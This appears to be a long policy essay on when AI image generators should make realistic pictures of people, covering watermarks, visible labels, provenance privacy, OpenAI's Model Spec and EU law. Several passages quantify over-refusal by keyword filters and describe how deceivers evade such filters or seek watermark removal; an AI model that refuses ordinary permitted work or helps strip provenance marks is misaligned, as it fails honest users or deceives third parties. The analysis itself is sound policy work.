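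The number of requests strengthens the argument. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 was meant for fraud, and that a filter caught all of those but also refused 1% of honest requests. Each week it would stop 30,000 fraudulent images and refuse about 30 million honest ones, a thousand for every fraud. This doesn't settle the matter, because a refused café owner loses a few minutes, while an insurer who pays a false claim may lose thousands of pounds. But it suggests why people who run these systems dislike broad refusals. OpenAI's Joanne Jang argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that small everyday benefits shouldn't have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. She added that companies rarely count the things people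 never make because a company feared the worst.

### Who needs people who look real

Advertisers are the obvious customers for realistic images. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* reproduced one of OpenAI's demonstrations, an advertisement for a stay in a traditional Korean house that shows a woman in Korean dress drinking tea. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can produce up to eight images from one request while keeping the characters and objects consistent, which suits film storyboards and campaigns that run in several formats. *How to prompt AI image generators for true photorealism* (Clark, 2026) offered help to people preparing campaigns with Adobe's Firefly generator.

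Realistic images also have everyday uses, such as stock pictures and mock-ups. Generated Photos, a website, lets customers choose the age, sex, hair colour and emotion of an invented face. The psychology experiment *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* took its 32 artificial faces from the site. For Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), a reporter uploaded a photo of a friend's tattooed arm and got back four designs, each shown on the arm beside the existing tattoo. Such a mock-up is more useful the more it looks like a photograph, because the friend wants to know how her arm would look.

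Documentary makers sometimes need a realistic invented face to hide a real one. David France's film *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows activists who help gay people escape persecution in Chechnya, and some of its subjects could have been killed if anyone had recognized them. France told Documentary Magazine that he didn't want "90 minutes of blurs and boxes" because he wanted audiences to see his subjects' emotions. His team replaced their faces with those of volunteers, using software that reproduced each expression. Broadcast reported that the BBC film *I'm an Alcoholic: Inside Recovery* gave new faces to three members of Alcoholics Anonymous who had agreed to speak only if nobody could identify them.

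A more recent example, Netflix's *The Investigation of Lucy Letby* (2026), was received less well. The documentary, about a British nurse convicted of murdering babies, used AI to disguise a friend of Letby's and the mother of a victim. Both had consented, and Netflix explained that they were anonymous by request or by court order. PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* (2026) reported that some viewers still found the faces unsettling and asked why the film-makers hadn't used a shadowed figure or hired actors. The complaint was partly that the faces weren't realistic enough, with expressions that didn't match the words. But a critic at CinemaBlend came to accept the technique because of its purpose.

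The makers of both *Welcome to Chechnya* and the Letby film told their audiences what they had done. *Welcome to Chechnya* opens with a card explaining that people fleeing for their lives "have been digitally disguised", according to befores & afters (2021). France's team could have made the effect undetectable, but exaggerated it in the first 20 shots so that viewers would know who was in danger, according to ISPR's *New documentary highlights positive use of deepfake technology* (2020). Netflix's Letby film shows the words "Digitally Anonymised" beside the altered faces. Supporters of visible labels can fairly cite both films, but the film-makers chose the words and the moment, and could explain why the faces were false, which a generator's standard logo could not do.

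Researchers have a different reason to want invented people. Hareli and David (2026), in *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, needed faces that varied in emotion and body weight, and recruiting actors for their weight raises ethical problems. They made 72 images with an open-weight FLUX model and showed each of 606 people one image. The participants could not reliably tell the images from photographs. Jang writes that OpenAI's model used to refuse the request "make this person heavier", so an earlier ChatGPT might have been no help with such a study. Thierry, Uddenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing variability in children’s faces*, created 500 faces of invented children for research on first impressions. Photographs taken from the internet would almost certainly have lacked the parents' consent. Other researchers have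 used synthetic faces to teach people to spot fakes, as in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*.

Police line-ups may be the clearest case in which a picture has to pass as a photograph. A witness looks at the suspect's picture among those of several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. If the suspect's picture stands out, a witness who remembers nothing may still choose it. If the fillers were AI-made, visible labels on them would point the witness to the suspect, whose picture would be the only one without a label.

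Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*, tested such fillers on 766 people who had watched a video of a staged assault. They estimated how often participants picked the suspect because the picture stood out rather than from memory, and found no such bias with AI-made fillers. The line-ups were also fairer than ones built from a database of real photographs. Some German states don't allow police to use real people's faces as fillers, so invented faces avoid a legal problem too. The pictures were only 142 by 214 pixels, though, which would have hidden some flaws.

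In *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues (2026) generated line-up fillers from the suspect's own photograph. Their 452 participants picked the right person out of eight about 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the suspect was identifiable but not obvious. However, every line-up contained the culprit, so the experiment can't show how often witnesses would accuse an innocent suspect. Software classified 98% of the fillers made for White suspects as matching the suspect's ethnicity, but only 53% of those made for Asian suspects, and a police officer would have to remove the mismatches.

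These examples show that wanting a picture without visible signs of AI is weak evidence of a bad purpose, and that some of the people who most need such a picture are protecting somebody. We can't tell from them what share of all requests is honest.

### Providers advertise the realism

When OpenAI launched Images 2.0, it praised the model's grasp of what makes a photograph look like one, "including the tiny flaws that add realism". For an earlier version, it published a sample prompt for a "2000s film camera-style photo" of two men looking bored at a children's party. Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead for images, told Axios in September 2026, "I don't want to be able to see ChatGPT in the world." She meant that pictures should express their makers' own styles instead of a single AI look, not that people should hide their use of AI. But a user who took her words literally would ask for pictures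 that nobody recognises as ChatGPT's.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* similarly promotes an open-weight model as overcoming the "AI look", with its oversaturated textures, and reaching new levels of photorealism.

It would be odd for a company to sell realism and then treat customers as suspects for requesting it. But the company could also resolve that inconsistency by selling less realism. Providers have a commercial reason to believe that realism is harmless, but at least one, OpenAI, doesn't quite believe it. Its safety document for the newer model, *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, repeats the company's warning about more convincing deepfakes.

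### Honest reasons to want a visible label gone

A developer complained that Google's star-shaped logo was ruining video projects because the video tool treated it as part of the scene. The complaint was only about the visible mark. Someone replied in the *Regression* thread that developers with a paid key could already get images without the star. If so, the logo mostly burdened people who hadn't paid, and a fraudster could afford the fee.

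Most reasons for wanting a picture without a visible logo are more ordinary. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* gave the examples of a presentation, a mock-up and a social media post, where the logo can be glaring. Before Google made the logo optional, users who wanted a clean picture often cropped it out or edited it away, which deceives nobody when the picture is for something like a slide about office furniture.

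Users have far fewer honest reasons to remove an invisible watermark than a visible label. An invisible watermark doesn't spoil an advertisement, become an object in a video made from the image, or reveal which face in a line-up is the suspect's. A provider can therefore leave off the visible label on request but refuse to remove the invisible marks, with little harm to honest users, except possibly those who have reason to fear being traced.

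### The view that the law should leave the tool alone

Some defenders of free expression go further and argue that the law should punish fraud, defamation and impersonation without regulating the generator at all. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, takes this view of most uses of AI. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argued that fraud is the same offence "whether you use a pen or a keyboard", because the person is liable, not the instrument. FIRE regards compulsory labels on lawful AI-made expression as compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US constitution restricts. It cited *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal court struck down a Californian law on election deepfakes, including its disclosure requirements. Elsewhere FIRE listed defamation, fraud, false light and forgery as the laws that it thinks already cover harmful deception.

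Two libertarian think tanks hold related positions. Reason Foundation's *Deepfakes, AI, and existing laws* warned that rules against realistic political deepfakes could catch satire that misleads a few viewers, regardless of its maker's intent, and that comedians might stop making such satire for fear of being sued. The Cato Institute (2026) opposed the NO FAKES Act, a bill to give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It conceded that the bill would stop malicious deepfakes but objected that it would also stop a wide range of lawful speech.

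The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman shares their confidence in existing law, but unlike those who want no federal law, she would consider one better than the current NO FAKES bill. Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, pointed out that virtually every American state protects people's control over the use of their identity, and that this protection usually extends beyond celebrities. She would judge any deepfake law by whether it ensures that the person depicted knowingly authorised the use and whether it protects the public from deception. In her view the NO FAKES bill fails on both counts, because it lets others control a person's likeness without proper consent and contains no rule against deceiving the public.

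This approach has practical appeal for open-weight models, which providers can barely police. Black Forest Labs advertises the realism of FLUX.1 Krea [dev], but the model's terms forbid uses such as harassment, non-consensual nudity and large-scale disinformation. The company also took steps before release to reduce misuse.

Relying on the law alone has a serious weakness because a lawsuit needs a defendant who can be identified. The false picture of Senator McConnell on life support came from an account on X, and even a successful lawsuit would have come long after people had seen it. Invisible marks can help by connecting a picture to a company that may know who made it. FIRE's argument doesn't rule out marks that a company adds by choice, because FIRE objects to governments compelling speech. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that opposes mandatory labels for AI content,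 recommended voluntary labels for all online content, whether made by people or AI, using standards such as C2PA.

### The objection that viewers learn nothing

An invisible mark doesn't help a person who scrolls past a fake and believes it. Its defenders can reply that anyone can check a suspicious picture with a public verification tool, and that platforms can read the mark and display their own label, as Meta does. A newspaper or fact-checker can run the check once and publish the result.

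Supporters of invisible marking can also question visible labels. *In Transparency We Trust?*, a Mozilla Foundation report by Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), gave visible labels a low rating, partly because bad actors can easily get around them and partly because they depend on viewers noticing and caring. A commentary published by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, predicted that ordinary people would go along with automatic labels and unscrupulous people would evade them. That prediction also applies to invisible marks, so it counts against relying on any mark and doesn't support making marks invisible.

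The reply only partly succeeds, because people check pictures they already doubt, and a good fake raises no doubt. Even Tom's Guide, which welcomed the optional logo, said visible labels were useful when people see a realistic picture without context. An invisible mark is better suited to someone with a reason to investigate, such as an insurer, an editor or a platform. Defenders of this view have to accept that some viewers will be fooled before anyone checks, or persuade platforms to check pictures on viewers' behalf.

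### The objection that marks can expose people

Permanent marks may also endanger people who have good reason to stay anonymous. In July 2026, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, published a report on this risk built around seven scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retold several. In one, a documentary maker who uses no AI installs editing software and enters her name and email address. By default, the software adds her account details to the C2PA metadata of every file she exports. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. When she sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, its metadata includes her name.

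Several of the dangers exist even when no name is attached to a picture. Someone who collects an activist's published pictures could piece together her movements from times, places and device details that look harmless one at a time. Some tools for checking pictures contact an outside server, which may log who checked which picture and from where. A government could also require creators to attach a verified identity before they publish, which the C2PA standard would allow without any change.

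Defenders of marking have a good answer to the documentary maker scenario. A mark has to show that a picture is AI-made, but it doesn't have to identify who made it. According to C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, its workflows require no sensitive information, and creators can sign anonymously or under a pseudonym and redact details. Under C2PA, the signer can also be a service or a device instead of a person. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways for a photographer to prove an affiliation with a news agency such as Reuters without revealing, even to the agency, which photographer signed. OpenAI's marks already leave out the user and the prompt.

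Anonymous signing doesn't always hide the source, as another WITNESS scenario shows. A human rights group removes its name from footage of war crimes, but the metadata still records which software produced the file. The group has published other work openly with the same software, and so few people in the region use it that a hostile state can link the footage to the group. The danger depends on how many people use the software. A mark showing only that a picture came from ChatGPT reveals little about who made it, because users make 3 billion images a week, but the name of a specialist tool might identify a single office.

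A harder problem is that a provider can act on proven misuse only if it keeps some record of which account made each picture. A government could use the same record to find a satirist that the provider uses to find an insurance fraudster. Leaving names out of the mark only moves this risk to the company's servers, so the remedy would have to be limits on how long companies keep such records and who may demand them.

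WITNESS does not conclude that marking should stop. Presenting the report, Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for safeguards against surveillance. The objection is therefore strongest against marks that carry someone's identity and laws that might require them, and much weaker against a watermark that records only which company's AI made the picture.

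### What a provider would do with requests A to E

The café owner behind request A gets the picture with invisible marks and no logo. Request B gets the same response. The provider makes a picture that looks like a real photograph, keeps its marks in, and does not tune the image against a detector. A laboratory can still use the result as a test image, and an advertising site that bans AI pictures can still look for the marks. The provider therefore never has to work out which kind of user sent the request.

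The approach carries the most risk with Request C. If the user mentions the insurance claim, the provider should refuse, because the argument doesn't require it to ignore a stated purpose. Otherwise it makes the flood picture and relies on the mark surviving and the insurer finding it. If that happens, the provider can close the account and a court can deal with the fraud.

The claim that deception lies in presentation is less persuasive for request D. Using a person's likeness without consent, most clearly in a sexual image, can wrong them even if nobody believes the picture. The generator can also often identify the person, so it has more information than it does about the flood. A provider could therefore accept the whole argument for invented people and still require consent for believable pictures of real ones, in line with the first of Rothman's tests. FIRE and the Reason Foundation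 would worry about how such a rule would affect satire of politicians, and would rather leave the false hospital picture to defamation law.

For request E, the provider should remove its visible logo if asked but refuse to remove the invisible marks. It has given up requiring the logo and judging users' motives because it relies on those marks, so removing them on request would leave it with no safeguard. If the file contains a name or location, the provider should redact those details on request and keep the statement that AI made the picture.

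## The case for refusing when the user asks to conceal or deceive

A provider that makes every picture and marks it invisibly gives requests A and B the same response, so the words "must pass an AI detector" make no difference. Supporters of refusal think those words should affect the response. Many people, including film-makers, psychologists and police forces, have innocent reasons to want a realistic picture, but far fewer have an innocent reason to need software to classify it as a photograph or to have its identifying mark removed. Supporters therefore see a request for concealment as evidence that the user means to deceive someone, and think a provider that agrees to it takes part in the deception.

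The argument for refusing has two parts. The first is that a request for concealment is evidence of an intent to deceive, which depends on how often deceivers ask for it compared with honest users. The second is that a company shouldn't hide the origin of its own images, no matter how many of the people asking are honest.

### How much the wording reveals

An example with assumed figures shows how strongly a request's wording might indicate an intent to deceive. A provider receives 10,000 requests for realistic pictures of people, and 1% come from users who aim to deceive. "Undetectable" or a similar word appears in 40% of those users' requests and 2% of the rest.

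- Deceptive requests with the wording: 100 × 0.40 = 40
- Honest requests with the wording: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- Chance that a request with the wording is deceptive: 40 ÷ (40 + 198) ≈ 17%

The wording is 20 times as common in deceptive requests as in honest ones, and it raises the chance of deception from 1% to about 17%, so a provider should not ignore it. But most people who use the wording are still honest, because honest users far outnumber deceivers. Refusing on the wording alone would turn away about five honest users for each deceiver it stopped, and it would miss the 60 deceivers who never used the wording.

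Whether five to one is acceptable depends on how much harm refusing prevents and how much it causes. If refusing a deceiver prevents harm *h* and refusing an honest user causes harm *c*, refusing is worthwhile when 40*h* is greater than 198*c*, or when *h* is more than about five times *c*. An insurer's loss of several thousand pounds is far more than five times the value of a few minutes of a café owner's time, so refusing seems clearly worthwhile.

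But by this reasoning, a provider would have to refuse all requests for realistic people, including fillers for police line-ups. Among all 10,000 requests, there are 99 honest ones for each deceptive one, and losing several thousand pounds is probably still worse than 99 people each losing a few minutes. The comparison also assumes that a deceiver who is refused gives up instead of trying another generator.

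The 17% figure depends heavily on the share of requests that are deceptive. If that share were one in 1,000, a request with this wording would have a 2% chance of being deceptive, and if it were one in 20, the chance would be 51%. A provider could count how often the wording appears in its logs, but it would learn which requests were deceptive mainly from discovered deceptions.

More specific wording could be much better evidence of deceptive intent. Users who ask for an "undetectable" image often only want skin with visible pores, but a request to remove an invisible watermark has few innocent explanations. If 5 of the 100 deceivers and 5 of the 9,900 honest users made that request, half of the people making it would be deceivers, although refusing them would affect only a small fraction of all deception.

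Other facts in the conversation can add to the evidence. Suppose the user who wants an "undetectable" picture of a flooded room mentioned an insurance claim earlier. If, among users who ask for "undetectable" pictures, deceivers are ten times as likely as honest users to mention a claim, the chance of deception rises from 17% to 67%.

### When deceivers drop the word

Deceivers who learn that the word "undetectable" leads to a refusal can leave it out. In the next table, the only assumption that changes is the share of deceivers who still use the wording.

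| Deceivers who use the wording | Deceptive requests refused | Honest requests refused | Chance that a refused request is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 198 | 17% |
| 10% | 10 | 198 | 5% |
| 2% | 2 | 198 | 1% |

In the last row, the wording doesn't help the provider identify deceivers, so refusing these 200 requests is no better than refusing 200 at random. If deceivers avoided the word even more than that, its presence would be slight evidence of honesty.

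Honest users would probably learn to avoid the filter too. A café owner whose request failed would probably retype it without the offending word, so the filter would also refuse fewer honest requests. Eventually it would mostly catch people who hadn't heard about it. Some of them would be careless fraudsters, and stopping them has some value.

Deceivers can easily drop the word because the generator makes much the same picture without it. But someone who wants a watermark removed has to ask for that in some form, even if they disguise the reason, because the provider won't do it otherwise. A rule against removing watermarks therefore still works after deceivers learn about it, at least on that provider's service, while a rule against a word soon stops working.

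### Helping as taking part

Suppose a customer brings an art restorer a reproduction of a famous painting, stamped "copy" on the back. If the restorer cleans the front and the customer later sells the painting as an original, few people would blame the restorer. Many would blame the restorer for agreeing to scrape off the stamp, even if the customer gave no reason. The customer might have a good reason, such as ink soaking through the canvas, but the stamp is there to protect later buyers, who have no say in its removal.

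When a provider marks an image, it states that its AI made the picture, and insurers, editors and platforms may rely on that statement. Removing the mark at a user's request withdraws a true statement from people outside the conversation. It would also conflict with some companies' own rules. Black Forest Labs forbids its users to distribute tools for removing marks from its images, and a generator that removed them on request would be such a tool.

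This argument is weaker when the concealment is good. The film *Welcome to Chechnya* hid people's faces to save their lives, and a company that helped would have taken part in something admirable. Responsibility for a concealment is a reason to refuse only if the concealment is wrong, so the provider still needs some idea of its purpose. But the film didn't need an invisible watermark removed, and so few honest users do that a provider can refuse all such requests without doing much harm.

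### What the published principles imply

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It is relevant to pictures because the language model that responds to the user typically decides whether to call an image generator as a tool.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), since superseded, required the model to refuse users who indicated illicit intent, even if it would have given other people the same help, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". In one example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who merely asks, but not for one who wants to know how much explosive to buy. It also should not decline to discuss the bomb with the second user and then give the volume of an ordinary sphere of the same size.

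The same reasoning applies to Request C if the user mentions the insurance claim. A charity could get the same picture just by asking, but this user has said it is for cheating an insurer. As in the bomb example, the provider should refuse to make the picture, rather than object to the fraud and then supply "just a flooded room".

The 2025 rule gives much less support for refusing request B, because wanting to pass a detector isn't illicit in itself. When a user's intent was unclear and no other rule applied, OpenAI wanted the model to assume the best and comply. It also acknowledged that scams are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour, because they depend on how people use the content afterwards. It left preventing them mainly to other parts of the system.

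On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

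These values give the insurer's interests some weight even though the insurer isn't the user. Norms also differ by audience, since people expect advertisements to use professional models, while an insurer treats a photograph attached to a claim as a record of what happened. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. An earlier mention of an insurance claim could affect how the model interprets a later request for a picture of a flooded room.

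The honesty value, as Newsroom America summarised it, requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. That would stop the model from falsely claiming to have removed a watermark, but wouldn't by itself stop it from making a picture that someone else uses to mislead.

How much the update changes in practice is uncertain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Request B is one of them.

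Opponents of refusal could cite another passage in the new Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, which criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" for replacing the person's judgment with its own. The passage is about paternalism towards users, such as someone about to send an angry email, not suspicion of them. But a model that infers fraud from the word "undetectable" is also guessing at a wish the user hasn't expressed.

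OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* raises the related objection that if the company trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Supporters of refusal can fairly answer that, in the clearest cases, no broad moral theory is needed. A model can refuse a request that states a plan for insurance fraud without one, and a rule against removing invisible marks applies to everyone, whatever their motives. The objection is stronger against refusals based on a hunch.

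Anthropic, another AI developer, has a comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Both approaches are useful for pictures, because a rule can settle in advance whether to remove a mark, but telling a film-maker's request from a fraudster's takes judgment. Neither kind of document guarantees how a model will behave. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it, and OpenAI acknowledged something similar about its own models in the 2025 Spec.

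### Between full help and refusal

The five-to-one calculation was based on the provider either making the picture or refusing. The provider has several other options, and some of them inconvenience honest users very little.

**The model can make the picture and decline the concealment.** Under the general guidance in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it can't proceed. With request B, it could supply the café picture and explain that the image still contains marks showing its origin and that it won't try to get the image past a detector.

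Suppose that 150 of the 198 honest users in the example only wanted believable skin and light. They would get what they wanted, and the other 48 would be disappointed. All 40 deceivers would get a marked picture but no help in hiding its origin. That is about one disappointed honest user for each deceiver, compared with five under outright refusal. However, the deceivers would still have a picture, which may fool anyone who never checks it.

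This is nearly the same as making every picture and marking it invisibly. The main difference is that the provider tells the user which part of the request it has declined. That matters to a laboratory, which might otherwise use the picture in an experiment believing it was unmarked.

If the purpose of the flood picture is unclear, the provider could offer to print "illustration" across the bottom. A charity could still use the labelled picture in its appeal, but it would be useless for an insurance claim. The offer fits the new Spec, under which, by Mowshowitz's description, the model should seek clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. It also fits Black Forest Labs' rule on false depictions, which allows some of them with an appropriate disclosure. But turning down the label is only weak evidence that a user means to deceive, since a film-maker would turn it down too.

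Refusing to make the picture is the right response when the user states a deceptive purpose, or when the other facts leave little doubt. A refusal can still be useful. The 2025 Spec let the model explain the possible consequences of illicit behaviour and suggest alternatives without shaming the user. Suppose someone's living room really did flood, but they took no photographs before clearing up. A generated picture would be false evidence, even if they think it only shows the truth, and it could lead the insurer to reject an honest claim. The provider could refuse to make it and instead help them list the damaged belongings, find receipts and ask the insurer what other evidence it accepts.

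Providers should act on repeated misuse. One picture of a flooded room is ordinary, but a provider should review an account that makes 40 in a week, each with a different householder. The provider has to choose carefully what it counts. Someone who copied a prompt containing "undetectable" from a website may use it 50 times for innocent pictures, so repeating the word is barely more evidence of misuse than using it once. A complaint from an insurer that includes a marked picture is much better evidence.

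The biological risk section of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes suspending accounts for ongoing patterns of misuse, and the company's general rules also let it withdraw access for other breaches. Warning the insurer would be a further step. In 2025, OpenAI told its models not to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Its staff could refer cases to the police after human review, but only if they involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, so a false claim for a ruined sofa would be very unlikely to qualify.

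### Users who lie, and questions about purpose

If stating a bad purpose leads to a refusal, users with bad purposes will lie or say nothing. This is a serious objection to any policy that relies on what users say about their purposes. Supporters can reply that some people don't think to lie, and that a false explanation can later help show that a fraud was deliberate. Neither reply helps much with a fraudster who is careful and never caught.

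Asking every suspicious user to explain themselves would add little. In the example, suppose the provider asks all 238 people who used the wording what the picture is for. Ten of the 40 deceivers give up or tell the truth, and the other 30 falsely say it is for an advertisement. If the provider believes every acceptable answer, the share of deceivers falls only from 17% of those asked to 13% of those who pass. The provider would also have questioned 198 honest people, some of whom would have good reason to resent it, such as a charity worker preparing a campaign about domestic violence.

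OpenAI's policy in 2025 was that the model should never ask about users' intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In an example about bombs, asking whether the user actually meant to build one counted as a violation. This is a sensible default, because the question inconveniences honest people, and anyone willing to lie can learn from it what to say.

The provider may need to know what the user means by "undetectable" before it can do the job, and it can ask whether they want a more natural look without asking why. Often it doesn't need to ask. The 2025 Spec let the model make a safe guess and state its assumptions, so the model could produce a natural-looking picture and mention that the invisible marks are still in it.

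For the few people who do need something unusual, checking who they are would work better than asking about each picture. A university laboratory that tests detectors could apply once, proving its affiliation and promising to keep the images within the study. OpenAI already raises the limits on its verification tool for researchers and newsrooms. But approved access would suit established institutions better than independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons but no affiliation to show.

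### How purpose changes requests A to E

Four facts should affect the provider's response more than the word "undetectable" does.

- A real person appears in the picture. Someone can then suffer harm even if few viewers believe it.
- The user wants the picture to prove a claim of fact, such as that a particular room flooded last Tuesday.
- The user names a victim, such as an insurer or a former partner whom the picture is meant to fool.
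- The user asks for marks to be removed. The provider can decline this without deciding whether the user is honest.

A provider shouldn't screen for these facts by keyword. An insurer's training manager might ask for "a fake flood photo for a false claim against us, to test our claims handlers". That request mentions a fake, a claim and a victim, but the victim is the person asking, so the system should make the picture and leave the marks in. A system has to read the whole request to see this, and OpenAI has moved in that direction. The OpenAI system card describes a monitor trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt, and reports that the company's safety evaluations have shifted from matching content to a list of categories towards judging the real risk of a harmful result.

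Request A contains none of the four facts, so the provider should give the café owner the picture. If the owner wanted the laughing woman to appear in a fake customer review, the provider should decline, because the picture would support a false claim that she had eaten there. The provider could still make a picture for an ordinary advertisement.

For request B, the provider makes the picture but declines to help it evade the detector. If the user adds that a particular advertising site bans AI images, they have named the party they want to mislead, and the case for refusing the picture becomes much stronger. The provider could instead suggest a site that accepts AI images. If the user is an approved laboratory, the provider could give it test images under the terms of its approval.

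How the provider should respond to request C depends almost entirely on whether the user mentions the claim. If the user does, the provider should refuse both the picture and any milder version of it. If not, the request looks like the charity's, and the provider has no good grounds for refusing, though it can offer to add the word "illustration" and leave its marks in. The largest gap in the case for refusal is therefore that careful fraudsters can avoid refusal by not mentioning the claim.

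The provider has more information for judging request D, because it may recognise the person. It should refuse a believable picture of a senator in a hospital bed if the user wants people to take it as news. If the user wants satire, it could offer an obviously absurd scene or a visible label. Someone who uploads a selfie and asks to appear in front of the Eiffel Tower has presumably consented, so that picture is fine unless the user wants it to support a false alibi. However, a label doesn't undo the harm of a sexual picture of a real person. OpenAI intended to keep "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes even while it was considering whether to allow erotica for adults.

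Request E is the clearest case for refusal. Removing the invisible mark would give the user an unmarked copy of the image, which they don't already have and which creates a new risk. The user might argue that the image is already theirs and that the provider would only be changing its form. The 2025 Spec did let the model translate, summarise or reformat sensitive material that users supplied, but the reason was that people who already have the material gain little from a new version. That reason doesn't apply to an unmarked copy, and the exception didn't override OpenAI's other policies.

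The provider could be more flexible about removing a visible logo, unless the logo is the only sign that a picture of a real politician is AI-made. It needs to look at both the image and the instruction to tell these cases apart. One of the safeguards for Images 2.5 analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together to catch malicious edits.

That kind of analysis will matter more as users type less. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), on 4 November the company released GPT-Image-2.6 and, for some of its models, added editing guided by marks on the picture. An instruction drawn on an image may contain no words that reveal the user's purpose, so the provider would have to judge the edit by what it does to the picture.

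## The case for visible labels and limits on realistic people

A provider that labels every realistic picture of a person doesn't need to know what the picture is for. Fraudsters can avoid a refusal by not mentioning their purpose, but their pictures would still be labeled. The café customer and the flooded living room would both be visibly marked as AI-made unless someone removed the label.

Supporters of visible labels care most about the viewer, who may be fooled but took no part in the request. They think viewers are entitled to know whether they are looking at a photograph, much as shoppers are entitled to know what is in their food. A visible label tells everyone who sees it, while an invisible mark only helps viewers who already doubt the picture and find the right tool to check it.

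Suppose that 100,000 people see each false picture and 1% of them check it with a verification tool. Even if the invisible mark always survives, only 1,000 people per picture learn that AI made it. If half of viewers notice a visible label, 50,000 learn this from each picture that keeps its label. Labels would therefore inform more people even if deceivers removed them from 97% of false pictures. These figures are invented, including the share of viewers who notice a label. The comparison is also a little unfair to invisible marks, because a fact-checker can run one check and tell thousands of readers.

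Labels also help people who publish real photographs. When Senator McConnell's office released a real photograph of him, social media users called it fake. Every realistic generated image that circulates without a label makes that reaction a little more reasonable, even if its maker meant no harm.

### Realistic people that nobody should make

A stricter version of this view is that some realistic pictures of people should not be made at all, because someone can crop out a label and the picture could then mislead people.

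The World Health Organization (WHO) applies such a rule to its own staff. Two entries in its guidance, *Internal facing* (Pujari, 2026) and *External facing* (Pujari, 2026), forbid them to use AI "to create or alter realistic images or videos of people, places or situations". Staff may generate animations and design elements if these are obviously not real and carry a label. The guidance explains that misleading images can breach trust and cause confusion and ethical issues. WHO has more to lose than most organisations, since it needs people to believe its photographs during an outbreak. If it used an invented patient in one leaflet, doubters would have a reason to question the real patients in its later leaflets.

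Under this rule, a WHO employee couldn't make a picture of a man in a flooded room for an appeal, even with the caption "illustration". WHO can accept that because it can use photographs or drawings instead, and its rule doesn't restrict anyone else. A provider that adopted the same rule would also stop police forces, psychologists and documentary makers from using its generator to make realistic faces.

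Providers have tried such limits. When OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a small group in April 2022, it told users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces, but it dropped that rule within months. In September 2022 it also began letting users upload and edit pictures of real faces, after hearing from film-makers, a reconstructive surgeon and others. By then anyone could download Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model without such a rule. Google stopped Gemini from generating people at all for about six months in 2024, though because of historically inaccurate pictures rather than deception. These cases show that a provider can impose a broad limit, but that doing so blocks much honest use.

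The case for a ban is much stronger when making the picture is itself the harm, because a label would not remedy it. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes two prohibitions that took effect across the EU on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

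### Marking and disclosure in European law

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to write into law the viewer's claim to know when a picture is artificial. Article 50 sets separate duties for companies that offer image generators and for anyone who uses one to make a deepfake.

The company, as the "provider", must mark its images so that software can recognise them as AI-made, and must provide a way to check them. This marking duty does not require a visible label, so ChatGPT can comply without one and Google can keep its logo optional.

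The user, called the "deployer", must disclose that a deepfake is AI-made by the time a viewer first sees it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without a special tool, so a deployer can't rely only on the provider's invisible watermark.

However, the definition of a deployer excludes people engaged in a personal, non-professional activity, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. This leaves a large gap in a law meant to protect viewers, because a private person who posted a false picture of a senator on life support would have no duty under Article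 50 to label it. An account that regularly earned money from its posts probably would have that duty, because the Commission counts regular economic benefit as professional activity.

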